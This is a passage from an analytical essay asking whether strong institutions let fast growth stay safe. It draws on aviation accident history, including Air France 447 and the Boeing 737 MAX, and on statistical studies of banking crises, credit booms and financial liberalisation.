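Airlines made about 20 times as many jet flights in 2025 as in 1965, but far fewer passengers now die in accidents. *Flying safer than ever*, published by Cirium, which sells aviation data, puts the typical toll before 2000 at about 1,000 passengers a year and the average over a recent five-year period at about 137. American road deaths did not peak until 1972. Aviation is therefore the best evidence for the view that strong institutions can make fast growth safe. The exception is the Boeing 737 MAX, which crashed twice in five months under the same institutions.

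### From barnstorming to federal regulation

After the First World War, American pilots bought surplus military trainers for as little as $50 and toured the country selling rides and performing stunts, a trade known as barnstorming. No federal law governed who could fly or what aircraft they could use. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Romance of the Air* (2021) reports 179 barnstorming accidents in 1923, with 85 deaths and 126 injuries. Nobody counted the flights, so there is no accident rate, but there were only 500 to 600 barnstormers.

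Figures for 1922 come closer to a test of steering. Time's *Aeronautics* reported a count by the industry's trade body, which found 1,200 civilian aircraft in the United States that year. Established companies, with repair shops, inspections and experienced pilots, operated half of them and had 12 accidents, while itinerant pilots had 122. That is 2 accidents per 100 aircraft against about 20. Stunts explain some of the difference, and the trade body had reason to make the itinerants look bad. Still, a tenfold gap is large, and it arose from steering inside firms, when neither group was federally regulated.

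*A Crash Course for Robotaxis*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that aircraft manufacturers asked for federal rules because people would not buy tickets if they associated flying with death. Barnstormers objected. Congress passed the Air Commerce Act in 1926, which required the Department of Commerce to license pilots, certify aircraft and enforce traffic rules, and also to promote the industry. The article gives a rate of about 100 fatal accidents per 100 million miles flown in the late 1920s and about 10 in the 1930s, though such round numbers are reliable only as orders of magnitude. Meanwhile, airline traffic grew by about 28 per cent a year, from 450,000 passengers in 1934 to 1.2 million in 1938.

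Part of that fall came from ending barnstorming, the most dangerous kind of flying. The new rules outlawed several stunts and made it nearly impossible to keep the old training planes in legal condition, which put the barnstormers out of business. The rules were a form of steering, but they worked by reducing deployment.

The department was slower to share what it learned. The Act required it to investigate accidents and tell the public their causes, according to America's Best History, but it did not release all its reports until 1931, after the football coach Knute Rockne died in a crash. It also had a conflict of interest because it investigated accidents in an industry it was supposed to promote. After a senator died in another crash in 1935, Congress set up an independent Air Safety Board, which began work in 1938. Two years later, the government merged the board into an agency that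 also regulated fares and routes.

In 1956 two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon and 128 people died. Congress responded in 1958 by creating the Federal Aviation Agency, now the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but does not regulate, began work in 1967. Since 1976 pilots and controllers have been able to report near-misses confidentially to a system that NASA runs.

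Most of these reforms came after a crash, so regulation lagged in aviation too, but only by two or three years after the Cutting and Grand Canyon crashes. Congress also began regulating aviation when few people had ever flown, whereas it waited until 1966 to regulate cars.

### Flights and fatal accidents since 1959

Commercial jets came into wide use in the late 1950s, helped in part by technology that safety regulators had no role in developing. Werfelman writes in *80 Years of Aviation Safety* that turbine engines, pressurised cabins and radar reached airlines from wartime air forces. The early rates in the table are Boeing's, as quoted by Werfelman. The later figures come from Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026), Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026), the UN civil aviation agency ICAO and the airline trade association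 IATA (2026).

| Period | Whose count | Flights (millions) | Fatal accidents | Fatal accidents per million flights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1959 | Boeing | – | – | over 35 |
| 1969 | Boeing | – | – | under 5 |
| 1959–2025 | Boeing | 998 | 645 | 0.65 |
| 2005 | Airbus | 23.3 | about 9 | 0.39 |
| 2024 | Airbus | 33.6 | 4 | 0.12 |
| 2025 | Airbus | 35.2 | 3 | 0.09 |
| 2024 | ICAO | about 37 | 10 | 0.27 |
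| 2025 | ICAO | 38 | 4 | 0.11 |
| 2025 | IATA | 38.7 | 8 | 0.21 |

The counts for 2025 differ by more than a factor of two because the four organisations count different things. Airbus and Boeing cover mainly Western-built jets. ICAO includes turboprops but only scheduled flights, and IATA adds charter flights. Airbus and Boeing also left out the year's worst accident, the June crash of Air India 171, because investigators had not yet settled its cause. The crash killed 260 people, and including it would raise Airbus's rate to 0.11.

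A single year's count means little when accidents are this rare. Airbus' *Aviation safety trends show need for continued vigilance* (2025) reported no fatal accidents in 2023 and four in 2024. If such accidents happen at random and average four a year, a year with anywhere from one to eight is unremarkable. Longer periods are more informative. Boeing reports that departures rose by 22 per cent between 2006–2015 and 2016–2025 while the fatal accident rate fell by 60 per cent, so the number of fatal accidents roughly halved (1.22 × 0.40 ≈ 0.49).

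Arnold Barnett, who studies air safety at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), prefers to measure the chance of dying per boarding. MIT News' *Study* reports the figures he calculated with Jan Reig Torra. The last column below is a rough estimate, interpolated between Airbus's yearly totals.

| Period | Risk of death per boarding | Jet flights accumulated by mid-period |
|---|---|---|
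| 1968–1977 | 1 in 350,000 | 40 million |
| 1978–1987 | 1 in 750,000 | 130 million |
| 1988–1997 | 1 in 1.3 million | 250 million |
| 1998–2007 | 1 in 2.7 million | 430 million |
| 2008–2017 | 1 in 7.9 million | 680 million |
| 2018–2022 | 1 in 13.7 million | 900 million |

The risk fell 39-fold over about half a century, or roughly 7 per cent a year. The robotaxi essay's figure, that flying is 1,000 times safer than in the 1970s, cannot be right for American airlines. It would mean one fatal accident per trillion miles, or one about every 140 years at the traffic the essay assumes, about 7 billion miles a year. But an American regional jet collided with an army helicopter near Washington in January 2025, and there had been other fatal accidents in the preceding two decades.

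The fatal accident rate fell about sevenfold between 1959 and 1969, faster than at any time since, even though rapid growth would have been most likely to overwhelm steering in the early years. Jet flights grew by about 16 per cent a year from 1965 to 1975 and by no more than 4 per cent a year in any decade after that. The 1959 rate is based on few flights, and engineers tend to find the worst faults of a new kind of aircraft early. Even so, the speed of growth alone predicts progress in safety as poorly here as it did for road deaths.

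### How an accident becomes a correction

On 1 June 2009 Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 carrying 228 people from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, crashed into the Atlantic. France's accident investigation agency, the BEA, reconstructed the flight in its *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012). Ice crystals had probably blocked the pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed. The readings became inconsistent, the autopilot disconnected, and the two co-pilots made control inputs that destabilised the aircraft. They did not recognise that it had stalled, meaning that its wings no longer produced enough lift. The captain, who had been resting, returned after a minute and a half but could not save the aircraft. It hit the water 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the first bad reading.

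The first step after a crash is an investigation. Under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation, the country where the aircraft is registered leads the investigation if the crash happens in international waters. France therefore led, and Brazil, the United States, Britain, Germany and Senegal sent representatives. France's investigation agency, the BEA, works to improve safety and does not assign blame, which gives people less reason to keep quiet.

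Investigators publish findings and recommendations, but only regulators can require changes, which they do by issuing airworthiness directives. A directive identifies an unsafe condition, lists the affected aircraft, and specifies the remedy and the deadline. Airlines may not fly an aircraft that has missed the deadline. The regulator responsible for the aircraft's design, which for Airbus is the European Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), usually issues one first. Under agreements between governments, it notifies other regulators, who then issue directives for their own airlines.

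| Step | Date | Days after the crash |
|---|---|---|
| BEA opens its investigation | 1 June 2009 | 0 |
| EASA announces that it will order new probes | 31 July 2009 | 60 |
| EASA publishes its proposed directive | 10 August 2009 | 70 |
| EASA issues the directive | 31 August 2009 | 91 |
| The FAA's matching directive takes effect | 8 September 2009 | 99 |
| EASA orders checks on the replacement probes | 23 September 2009 | 114 |
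| Deadline for American airlines to replace probes | 7 January 2010 | 220 |
| Search teams recover the flight recorders | May 2011 | about 700 |
| BEA publishes its final report | 5 July 2012 | 1,130 |

EASA issued the binding order almost three years before the final report, and before anybody had found the wreck. It acted on reports of false airspeeds from other A330s and A340s, and described its directive as a "precautionary measure", according to FlightGlobal. It could act on a suspicion because the remedy was cheap and would do little harm if the suspicion proved wrong. This is close to what Collingridge meant by a corrigible decision.

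Although the FAA skipped the usual public comment period, the supply of parts determined much of the timetable. The agency explains in *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus Model A330–200 and –300 Series Airplanes* (2009) that it allowed 120 days because replacement probes were in short supply, and that a shorter deadline might have grounded aircraft until parts arrived. A measure of steering capacity that covered only regulators would have missed this bottleneck.

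Australian Aviation's *EASA AD for A330 pitots* (2009) describes loose connections on some of the replacement probes, which could leak air and again give false airspeeds. EASA gave airlines five days to check them, according to its *AD 2009-0202R1* (2010).

The correction took about seven months from the crash, but response time starts with the first sign of harm, which came earlier. In September 2007, 20 months before the crash, Airbus published optional instructions for replacing the older type of French-made probe with a newer one. The American deadline came about 28 months after those instructions. Even that count may be too short, because in 2004 the FAA had already ordered airlines to replace probes on some A330s and A340s. On some of those aircraft, it required the same model it ordered them to remove in 2009. The newer French probe might not have solved the problem either. It did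 better in heavy rain, but regulators did not think it had proved as robust against high-altitude ice as an American rival.

Replacing the probes addressed the first event in the accident but not the crew's response. BEA made 41 recommendations, many of them on training, to regulators in several countries and to ICAO. *Expect the Unexpected* (Werfelman, 2012) reports that BEA called for training that prepares crews for unusual and unexpected events. Regulators eventually required airline pilots to practise recovering from stalls. American airlines had until March 2019, almost ten years after the crash, to comply with a rule that was prompted at least as much by another 2009 accident, near Buffalo. Response times to a single accident can therefore range from three months for a binding order on equipment to nearly a decade for changes in pilot training.

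### The Boeing 737 MAX

In 2010 Airbus announced the A320neo, a version of its best-selling short-haul jet with more efficient engines. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) describes how Boeing then had to choose between designing a new aircraft and modifying the 737, a design from the 1960s. Modifying the 737 was quicker and cheaper. Boeing could also certify the modified aircraft as a variant of the existing 737, which would spare airlines the cost of simulator training. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed that training.

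The new engines were larger and changed how the aircraft handled. To compensate, Boeing added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated it was pointing too high. Boeing first intended MCAS to act only in rare conditions, but during development gave it more authority and let it depend on a single sensor. Each change was assessed as acceptable.

Boeing employees acting as the FAA's authorised representatives did much of the safety analysis for the 737 MAX's certification. Congressional investigators later found that FAA managers had overruled their own engineers who raised concerns. Delegation lets a regulator with limited staff keep up with a manufacturer's timetable, and the FAA had used it for earlier Boeing aircraft with good records, so delegation alone cannot explain the crashes. But it makes steering capacity hard to measure, because a count of the hours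 of safety analysis behind the MAX would include hours worked by people whose employer needed the aircraft to be certified.

Barkett and colleagues see the MAX as a case in which an organisation came to accept departures from its safety norms because nothing had yet gone wrong. They chose it because investigators had documented it thoroughly, and they acknowledge that such cases cannot show how often such drift ends in disaster.

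On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air MAX crashed into the sea off Indonesia after a faulty sensor reading had repeatedly triggered MCAS, killing all 189 people on board. The FAA issued an emergency directive nine days later, ten times as fast as EASA's final directive on the probes. The directive changed only the flight manual, adding instructions for pilots to follow if the nose kept going down, and left the software as it was. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in much the same way, killing 157, although airlines had had the new instructions for four months. China grounded the MAX the next day, the European Union on 12 March and the United States on 13 March.

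The second 737 MAX crash came 132 days after the first, and American regulators stopped the flights 135 days after the first. They had issued a directive only nine days after the first crash, but that does not count as the response time because the directive did not prevent the second.

An estimated 130,000 MAX flights were at risk in the 132 days between the crashes. The worldwide fleet grew from 246 aircraft when the FAA issued its emergency directive to 387 at the grounding, when they were making about 8,600 flights a week, or 22 per aircraft. At that rate, an average fleet of about 316 would have made some 7,000 flights a week. If the aircraft flew more often than the schedules indicate, the total could be nearer 190,000. The three days between the second crash and the American grounding added fewer than 4,000 flights.

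Deployment speed mattered, but less than the delay in grounding the fleet. If Boeing had delivered no aircraft after the first crash, the existing fleet would still have made about 100,000 flights, so growth accounts for roughly a fifth of the exposure. Grounding the fleet when the FAA issued its directive would have avoided more than 90 per cent of the exposure.

Whether 132 days was too long depends on how dangerous each flight was, and the estimates available at the time differed widely. The MAX had made nearly 200,000 flights before the Lion Air crash. At one crash per 200,000 flights, another 130,000 flights over the 132 days would bring an expected 0.65 crashes, or a 48 per cent chance of at least one. In an analysis that a congressional committee published a year later, the FAA estimated in December 2018 that there would be about 15 more crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody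 fixed the software. Boeing expected at the time that the fleet would reach about 4,800 aircraft. If each made 1,200 flights a year for 30 years, the FAA's figure works out to one crash per 11.5 million flights, or about a 1 per cent chance of a crash during the 132 days.

The ratio of response time to time available varies just as much. The FAA did not clear the MAX to fly again until 18 November 2020, 107 weeks after the Lion Air crash. If the aircraft had kept flying 7,000 flights a week until then, the expected time to another crash would have been 29 weeks on the first estimate, giving a ratio of 3.7. On the FAA's estimate, it would have been more than 30 years, giving a ratio of 0.07. The first estimate is weak because it rests on a single crash, but the FAA's seems to have relied on pilots responding correctly to a failure that one crew had just been unable to handle. The ratio therefore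 depends on a probability that regulators could only guess at while they were deciding, whereas the Knight Capital ratio depended on which loss one chose as the limit.

Regulators took 135 days to ground the MAX and 220 days to get new probes onto the A330. The A330s and A340s kept flying during those seven months and no second aircraft crashed, so people remember Air France 447 as an example of the system working. Much of the difference between the two cases comes from how dangerous each fault was per flight, and part of it may be luck. A list of disasters would include the MAX but omit the probes, even though the probes took longer to correct.

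The eventual correction to the MAX seems to have worked. Boeing put the aircraft's rate of fatal hull losses (crashes that destroy the aircraft and kill somebody on board) at 0.27 per million departures by the end of 2025. That implies about 7 million departures, nearly all since the MAX returned to service, but both losses happened before then, in 2018 and 2019. At the rate before the grounding, there would have been dozens more. The overall rate is still more than three times that of the previous generation of 737 because it includes those two crashes. Boeing's wider problems continued after MCAS was corrected, however. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new MAX in flight because workers had not refitted four bolts.

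### Better aircraft, experience and wary passengers

Better engineering could explain most of aviation's safety record, with investigators and regulators contributing little. Airbus sorts jets into four generations. The third, from 1980, introduced electronic displays and computerised navigation, and the fourth, from 1988, has flight controls that stop pilots from exceeding safe limits. Over the ten years to 2025, third-generation aircraft had 0.14 fatal accidents per million flights and fourth-generation aircraft had 0.04. Crashes into terrain were 87 per cent rarer in the third generation than in the second, and losses of control were 91 per cent rarer in the fourth than in the third.

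Airbus has an interest in this comparison, because its own aircraft made 79 per cent of the fourth generation's flights. It also mixes up the aircraft with the people who fly them. Older aircraft often carry cargo, as Flight Safety Foundation's *2025 Safety Report* (2026) notes, and cargo airlines may differ from passenger airlines in other ways. Nor can newer aircraft account for the whole improvement. If third-generation jets had made every flight in the last decade at their own rate of 0.14, the overall rate would still have been well under half of the 0.39 recorded in 2005, when that generation already did most of the flying. (A single year is a noisy baseline, and some second-generation jets were still in service then.)

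Some of the technology resulted from steering. Regulators made ground-proximity warning systems compulsory in the 1970s after a series of crashes into terrain, so the fall in such crashes was due to regulation as well as electronics. Jet engines, however, are more reliable than piston engines regardless of who regulates them.

Another possibility is that airlines learn by flying, as Minter thought drivers did. This idea usually assumes that every doubling of accumulated experience reduces the accident rate by the same proportion. The figures in the table of risk per boarding do not fit that assumption well. Between the first period and the third, accumulated flights grew about sixfold and the risk of death fell by a factor of 3.7, or 39 per cent per doubling. From the third to the fifth, accumulated flights grew only 2.7-fold but the risk fell by a factor of 6.1, or about 71 per cent per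 doubling. The risk fell by 6 or 7 per cent a year in the earlier stretch and 9 per cent a year in the later one, so a steady yearly improvement fits better, though not perfectly. Barnett's figures cover more kinds of aircraft than Airbus's and include deliberate attacks, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but these differences are too small to explain the gap between 39 and 71 per cent.

This supports Koornstra's side of the argument about roads, and with it the case for slower growth. But time stands in for whatever changed over the period, including investigators' growing knowledge. Investigators' experience may also matter more than pilots'. An airline can fly for decades without encountering iced-up probes, then learn about them from another airline's crash.

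Passengers also have more power over airlines than pedestrians have over cars, because they can choose not to fly. The essay on robotaxis cites research from the 1960s and 1980s which found that people tolerate risks about 1,000 times higher when they take them voluntarily, and passengers have no control over how a pilot flies. Fear of losing passengers gives the industry a reason to prevent crashes, but it works poorly against particular faults. Few passengers know which model they are boarding or could judge its software, and airlines kept filling MAX aircraft for four months after the Lion Air crash. Where fear had an effect, it often worked through steering. Manufacturers asked for regulation in 1926 because they worried about ticket sales, and public grief over Rockne's death got the accident reports published.

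Comparing countries might separate the effects of steering from those of technology better than comparing years, because airlines everywhere buy from the same few manufacturers. Barnett and Reig Torra found that passengers in their worst group of countries were 36.5 times as likely to die per boarding in 2018–2022 as those in the best group. Differences in aircraft alone could hardly produce such a gap. But the researchers grouped countries by their safety records, so some of the gap results from the grouping itself.

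IATA's comparison of airlines has a similar weakness. Airlines on its safety audit register had 0.98 accidents per million flights in 2025, compared with 2.55 for the rest. The audit may make airlines safer, or well-run airlines may be more likely to sign up for it.

IATA also publishes the share of accident investigations for which governments completed a report as the Chicago Convention requires. This measure of steering does not depend on how many accidents a region has. Worldwide, the share was only 63 per cent for investigations from 2019 to 2023.

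| Region | Reports completed, 2019–2023 | Accidents per million flights, 2021–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Commonwealth of Independent States | 81% | 2.26 |
| North America | 78% | 1.33 |
| Europe | 75% | 1.11 |
| Asia-Pacific | 68% | 0.99 |
| North Asia | 67% | 0.18 |
| Middle East and North Africa | 67% | 1.01 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 60% | 2.02 |
| Africa | 19% | 9.37 |

Across all eight regions, the rank correlation between completed reports and accidents is close to zero. Taken alone, Africa seems to support the steering account strongly, with by far the fewest completed reports and the most accidents. Without Africa, regions that completed more reports had somewhat more accidents (a rank correlation of about 0.4), which is the opposite of what the account predicts. North Asia, which includes China's large and fast-growing market, completed about two thirds of its reports and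 had the lowest accident rate in the world.

That does not show that investigations are useless, because eight regions are very few and the accident rates include minor events such as tail strikes. A more basic problem is that corrections made in one region also help others. When French investigators and European regulators got the probes replaced, airlines in countries that had investigated nothing benefited too. A region's own reports are therefore a poor measure of the steering that protects its passengers, and the better the international system works, the harder it is to detect its effect by comparing regions.

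Passengers' fear helped to produce regulation, regulators required some of the new equipment, and richer countries tended to get newer aircraft, better-trained inspectors and more experienced pilots together. It is therefore impossible to tell from the record how much each of these would have reduced accidents on its own. The most useful comparison for testing the claim would be a country that let jet travel grow quickly for decades while staying outside the international system of certification and investigation, but the record contains no such country.

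ICAO's audits of governments come closer to measuring steering capacity. They score each country on its laws, inspectors, technical expertise and follow-up, whether or not it has had a crash. The world average was 69 per cent in 2025, and resolving known safety problems and keeping enough qualified staff were among the weakest areas. Researchers could use each country's score and traffic growth in one period to test whether fast growth raised the accident rate in the next period more in countries with low scores. Fatal accidents are now so rare that researchers would need to pool many years of data, or use less serious events, to detect an effect of ordinary size.

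## Financial crises: credit growth, liberalisation and supervision

Banking crises are frequent enough to study statistically, while fatal air accidents are now too rare. *Systemic Banking Crises Database* (Laeven and Valencia, 2026) lists 164 crises between 1970 and 2025, including borderline cases. Economists have also asked whether financial change does more harm where institutions are weak, which is close to the prediction that faster deployment causes more accidents where steering capacity is weak.

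Banks design new products, sell them widely and sometimes discover the faults only after many people depend on them. Nobody intends the crisis that follows, so it is reasonable to call it an accident, even though a loan is a contract rather than a machine. In finance, deployment speed is the yearly growth of credit or of a particular instrument. Steering capacity is the ability of bank supervisors to find and stop dangerous lending, and of courts and officials to enforce the rules.

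The comparison with machines has limits. Lending has no unit of exposure like the kilometre or the flight, so researchers count crises per country per year, regardless of how much each country's banks lend. Bank failures also spread, because depositors who see one bank close may withdraw money from others. And some crises have little to do with new or fast-growing credit. Most of the 13 that Laeven and Valencia have added since their 2020 update followed shocks from outside the financial sector, such as the fall in oil prices that began in late 2014 and damaged banks in Angola, Chad and Azerbaijan.

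### When a crisis begins

A banking crisis can develop over several years, so researchers need a rule for dating it. Laeven and Valencia date the start to the first year with both significant distress in the banking system, such as runs, losses or closures, and significant government intervention.

Very severe damage is enough without the second condition. The thresholds are bad loans above 20 per cent of all loans, closures of banks with at least 20 per cent of the system's assets, or restructuring costs above 5 per cent of GDP. Otherwise the government must have taken at least three of six measures:

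- freezing deposits or temporarily closing the banks
- nationalising important banks
- spending at least 3 per cent of GDP on restructuring
- providing emergency liquidity worth at least 5 per cent of deposits and foreign liabilities
- guaranteeing banks' debts
- buying assets worth at least 5 per cent of GDP

Laeven and Valencia say plainly that these thresholds rest on judgment.

The bank failures of March 2023 fell short of Laeven and Valencia's thresholds for a systemic banking crisis. Customers of Silicon Valley Bank in California withdrew $42 billion on 9 March, nearly a quarter of its deposits, and two other sizeable American banks failed within two months. The authorities protected all depositors at the first two banks to fail and opened a new lending facility, but emergency lending peaked at about 1 per cent of American banks' liabilities. The Swiss central bank lent Credit Suisse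 168 billion francs, or 4.5 per cent of the Swiss banking system's liabilities, just under the threshold. Laeven and Valencia credit early intervention with stopping the American runs from spreading.

A list of crises compiled in this way partly reflects how governments responded. Quick, narrow action can keep an episode off the list, and a large precautionary rescue can put a country on it. This makes it hard to measure steering separately from the accidents.

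Other lists define a crisis differently. The one used in *Predictable Financial Crises* (Greenwood, Hanson and colleagues, 2022) counts a crisis when bank shares fall by more than 30 per cent and bank failures are widespread, or when there is a banking panic. It dates British crises to 1973, 1991 and 2008. A second list has 1974, 1991 and 2007, and a third adds crises in 1984 and 1995. Depending on the list, the chance that a crisis starts in a given country and year is 4.0, 2.6 or 3.6 per cent.

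### Credit booms as a warning

Schularick and Taylor (2012), in *Credit Booms Gone Bust*, assembled data on bank lending in 14 rich countries from 1870 to 2008 to test whether loan growth predicts crises. In their simplest model, the probability of a crisis is a constant plus a weighted sum of inflation-adjusted loan growth in each of the previous five years. The weights add up to about 0.4. If loans grow 7 percentage points (one standard deviation) a year faster than usual for five years, the probability of a crisis rises by 0.4 × 7 = 2.8 percentage points. This is a large increase relative to the base rate, since crises begin in just under 4 per cent of country-years.

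They also measured how well the model separates crisis years from quiet ones, using the probability that it rates a randomly chosen crisis year as riskier than a randomly chosen quiet year. A coin toss would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1. The preferred version scored 0.72. It scored 0.65 for the years after 1983, when each forecast used only earlier data. Credit growth therefore meets a modest version of the requirement that a measure predict cases that weren't used to build it.

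Schularick and Taylor did not include supervision in their model, but they fitted the model separately to the years before and after the Second World War. After the war, governments supervised banks more closely and insured more deposits, and central banks lent more readily in emergencies. Their coefficients imply that five years of loan growth 7 percentage points above normal multiplied the odds of a crisis (the chance of a crisis divided by the chance of none) by about 3.9 before the war and about 2.0 after it.

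That is the direction the claim predicts, but the gap between the two coefficients is only about 1.2 times its standard error, so it could easily be due to chance. Countries also left the gold standard between the two periods, among many other changes. The post-war crises that did happen were no less damaging to the economy.

Greenwood and colleagues found a much stronger warning sign by combining credit growth with asset price growth. They sorted country-years from 42 countries between 1950 and 2016 by how fast debt relative to GDP and asset prices had risen over the previous three years. The table gives the share of country-years in which a crisis began within the next three years.

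| Growth over the previous three years | Business debt and share prices | Household debt and house prices |
|---|---|---|
| Debt in middle fifth, prices in middle third | 8% | 3% |
| Debt in middle fifth, prices in top third | 11% | 1% |
| Debt in top fifth, prices in bottom third | 19% | 28% |
| Debt in top fifth, prices in middle third | 19% | 13% |
| Debt in top fifth, prices in top third | 45% | 37% |

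They call the last row the "red zone". In normal times, when neither debt nor prices are growing fast, the comparable figure is about 7 per cent. Only 13 or 14 per cent of red-zone years led to a crisis within a year, so governments usually have some time to act.

More than half of red-zone years had no crisis in the next three, although some of those warnings were just early. The United States was in the household red zone from 2002 to 2006 and its crisis began in 2007, so the three-year rule counts the 2002 and 2003 warnings as false alarms and the later ones as correct. The country-years are also not all independent, because red-zone years come in runs and many countries boomed together in the mid-2000s. Greenwood and colleagues allow for this in their statistics, and the result holds when they end the analysis before 2008.

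Fast lending is therefore more dangerous when prices are also rising fast. But this interaction is between two signs of a boom, so it does not show whether good supervision would have made the same boom safer.

### Liberalisation and the rule of law

In *Financial Liberalization and Financial Fragility*, Demirgüç-Kunt and Detragiache (1998) examined whether liberalisation makes crises more likely, and whether the effect is smaller where institutions are strong. From the 1970s, many governments liberalised by lifting limits on interest rates, letting new banks open and selling state-owned ones. Under a ceiling on interest rates, a bank cannot charge enough to make a risky loan worthwhile. Once the ceiling is lifted, it can, but its staff may never have had to judge such borrowers. New competitors also reduce profits, so a bank's owners have less to lose if they gamble and lose their banking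 licence.

The study covered 53 rich and developing countries from 1980 to 1995. A country counted as liberalised from the first year in which it freed some interest rates. An episode counted as a crisis if bad assets exceeded 10 per cent of banking assets, a rescue cost at least 2 per cent of GDP, banks were nationalised on a large scale, or there were widespread runs or emergency measures such as a deposit freeze. The sample contained 639 country-years and 32 crises, after excluding years when a crisis was already under way.

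Their model is a logit, which works with the logarithm of the odds so that the probability always stays between 0 and 1:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* + *b* × *L* + *c* × *L* × *Q* + controls

Here *p* is the probability that a crisis begins, *L* is 1 in a liberalised country and 0 otherwise, and *Q* is a score for the quality of institutions. The controls include economic growth, inflation, real interest rates and earlier credit growth. If *c* is negative, liberalisation is less dangerous where institutions are better.

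They first estimated the model without the *Q* term and found *b* = 1.761, which means that liberalisation multiplied the odds of a crisis by e^1.761, or 5.8. For Chile in 1981 the model gives a crisis probability of 17.4 per cent, or odds of 0.174 ÷ 0.826 = 0.211. Dividing these odds by 5.8 gives 0.036, or a probability of 3.5 per cent, which is the model's estimate for Chile had it not liberalised.

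The raw figures show a smaller difference. Liberalised countries made up 63 per cent of the observations and 78 per cent of the crises, so crises were about twice as frequent in them as in other countries. Much of the estimated effect therefore depends on the controls. One control is income per person, which matters if richer countries tended both to liberalise earlier and to have fewer crises.

Demirgüç-Kunt and Detragiache then added the interaction, testing one measure of institutions at a time. For "law and order", which a commercial risk-rating firm scores from 0 to 6, they found *b* = 1.770 and *c* = −0.405. The table applies these to an imaginary country that would have a 3 per cent chance of a crisis each year without liberalisation.

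| Law and order score | *b* + *c* × *Q* | Odds multiplied by | Yearly chance of a crisis after liberalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.770 | 5.9 | 15.4% |
| 3 | 0.555 | 1.7 | 5.1% |
| 6 | −0.660 | 0.52 | 1.6% |

Liberalisation adds more than 12 percentage points to the yearly risk at a score of 0, and about 2 points at a score of 3. Above 4.4, it appears to make banks safer.

Other measures of institutions also suggest that good institutions give protection, but the estimated amount varies by measure. A higher score is better on every measure, so a high corruption score means little corruption.

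| Measure (scale) | *c* (standard error) | Odds multiplied by, at worst score | Odds multiplied by, at best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law and order (0–6) | −0.405 (0.205) | 5.9 | 0.52 |
| Corruption (0–6) | −0.403 (0.215) | 6.2 | 0.55 |
| Quality of bureaucracy (0–6) | −0.380 (0.223) | 6.1 | 0.62 |
| Contract enforcement (0–4) | −0.938 (0.574) | 114 | 2.7 |
| Bureaucratic delay (0–4) | −0.727 (0.678) | 58 | 3.1 |

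The best institutions remove the danger of liberalisation on the first three measures, but on the last two, liberalisation still roughly triples the odds of a crisis even in the best-run countries. The estimates are imprecise because only 21 or 22 crises remain once the sample is limited to countries with scores. For law and order, the 95 per cent confidence interval for *c* runs from about −0.81 to very close to zero.

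More seriously, the results list no separate term for law and order, which enters the model only when a country has liberalised. This amounts to assuming that good courts make no difference to banks in countries that still control interest rates. If good courts prevent crises everywhere, the model would wrongly show them weakening the effect of liberalisation. This may explain the surprising result that liberalisation makes the best-governed countries safer.

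The study also does not measure the speed of liberalisation. Greece and Japan freed their banks gradually while Egypt and Mexico did so quickly, but *L* has the same value for all four once they start. The danger was also not greatest just after the change. When Demirgüç-Kunt and Detragiache counted only the first three years of liberalisation, the effect was small and not statistically significant. If institutions were overwhelmed at first and then caught up, we would expect a larger effect in those years. However, lending booms take time to build, and in many countries the first year marks only a partial reform.

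The controls include credit growth, which does measure speed. When credit had grown 10 percentage points faster two years earlier, the odds of a crisis were about a quarter higher, though this estimate was only weakly significant. Demirgüç-Kunt and Detragiache had data on both credit growth and institutions but don't report a test of the interaction between them, which would have tested the claim more directly.

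They conclude that countries should liberalise gradually and build up their institutions early. Their results support the advice about institutions better than the advice about pace, because they did not compare fast and slow reformers. They also found that delay can mean lower growth. In countries where inflation had exceeded interest rates before the reform, so that savers were losing money, liberalisation was associated with annual economic growth 0.7 to 0.9 percentage points higher, through a larger financial system, even if a banking crisis followed.

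### Supervisors' legal powers

Law and order is a broad measure, and many countries with good courts have had careless bank supervisors. Barth, Caprio and Levine (2002), in *Bank Regulation and Supervision*, measured supervision itself by surveying regulators in 107 countries, mostly in 1999. They found no statistical relationship between the probability of a systemic crisis and supervisors' official powers, independence or experience.

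Their index counts supervisors' legal powers, such as the power to stop a bank from paying dividends, replace its managers or declare it insolvent. In *Reassessing the Rationale and Practice of Bank Regulation and Supervision*, Barth, Caprio and Levine (2007) stress that a survey of such powers cannot measure how well supervision works in practice. Expert assessments have problems too. In 2005 sub-Saharan Africa was one of the highest-scoring regions in the official international assessments of bank supervision. Barth and colleagues found this highly implausible given how little money its supervisors had, and suspected political bias.

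The 2002 study also measured supervision after most of the crises it examined. If governments gave supervisors more powers in response to a crisis, this could hide a real benefit of supervision. Barth and colleagues acknowledge that crises may have influenced regulation. They used statistical methods to reduce the problem, and found that the few rules for which they had historical data had changed little.

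These findings are compatible with those of Demirgüç-Kunt and Detragiache, because a legal power protects nobody if officials do not use it or use it to benefit their friends. Barth and colleagues doubt that any supervisory powers would have let Indonesia's central bank discipline banks connected to President Suharto's family. In their later work, which used a larger survey, stronger powers were associated with more corruption in lending and no improvement in stability. They found some evidence that such powers help banking develop where democratic institutions are strong, but only about ten countries met that standard.

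In the 2002 study, generous deposit insurance made crises more likely, perhaps because insured depositors have no reason to monitor their bank. A stronger rule of law weakened this effect, but official powers and strict capital rules did not. The effect would have disappeared only at a rule-of-law score of 7.4, above the scale's maximum of 6.

### Mortgage securities and credit derivatives before 2008

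The United States had strong courts and powerful supervisors but was still at the centre of the largest financial crisis since the 1930s. American lenders made about $190 billion of subprime mortgages (loans to people with poor credit records) in 2001 and about $600 billion in 2006, an increase of roughly 26 per cent a year. Financial firms packaged about three quarters of the 2006 loans into securities and sold them to investors around the world.

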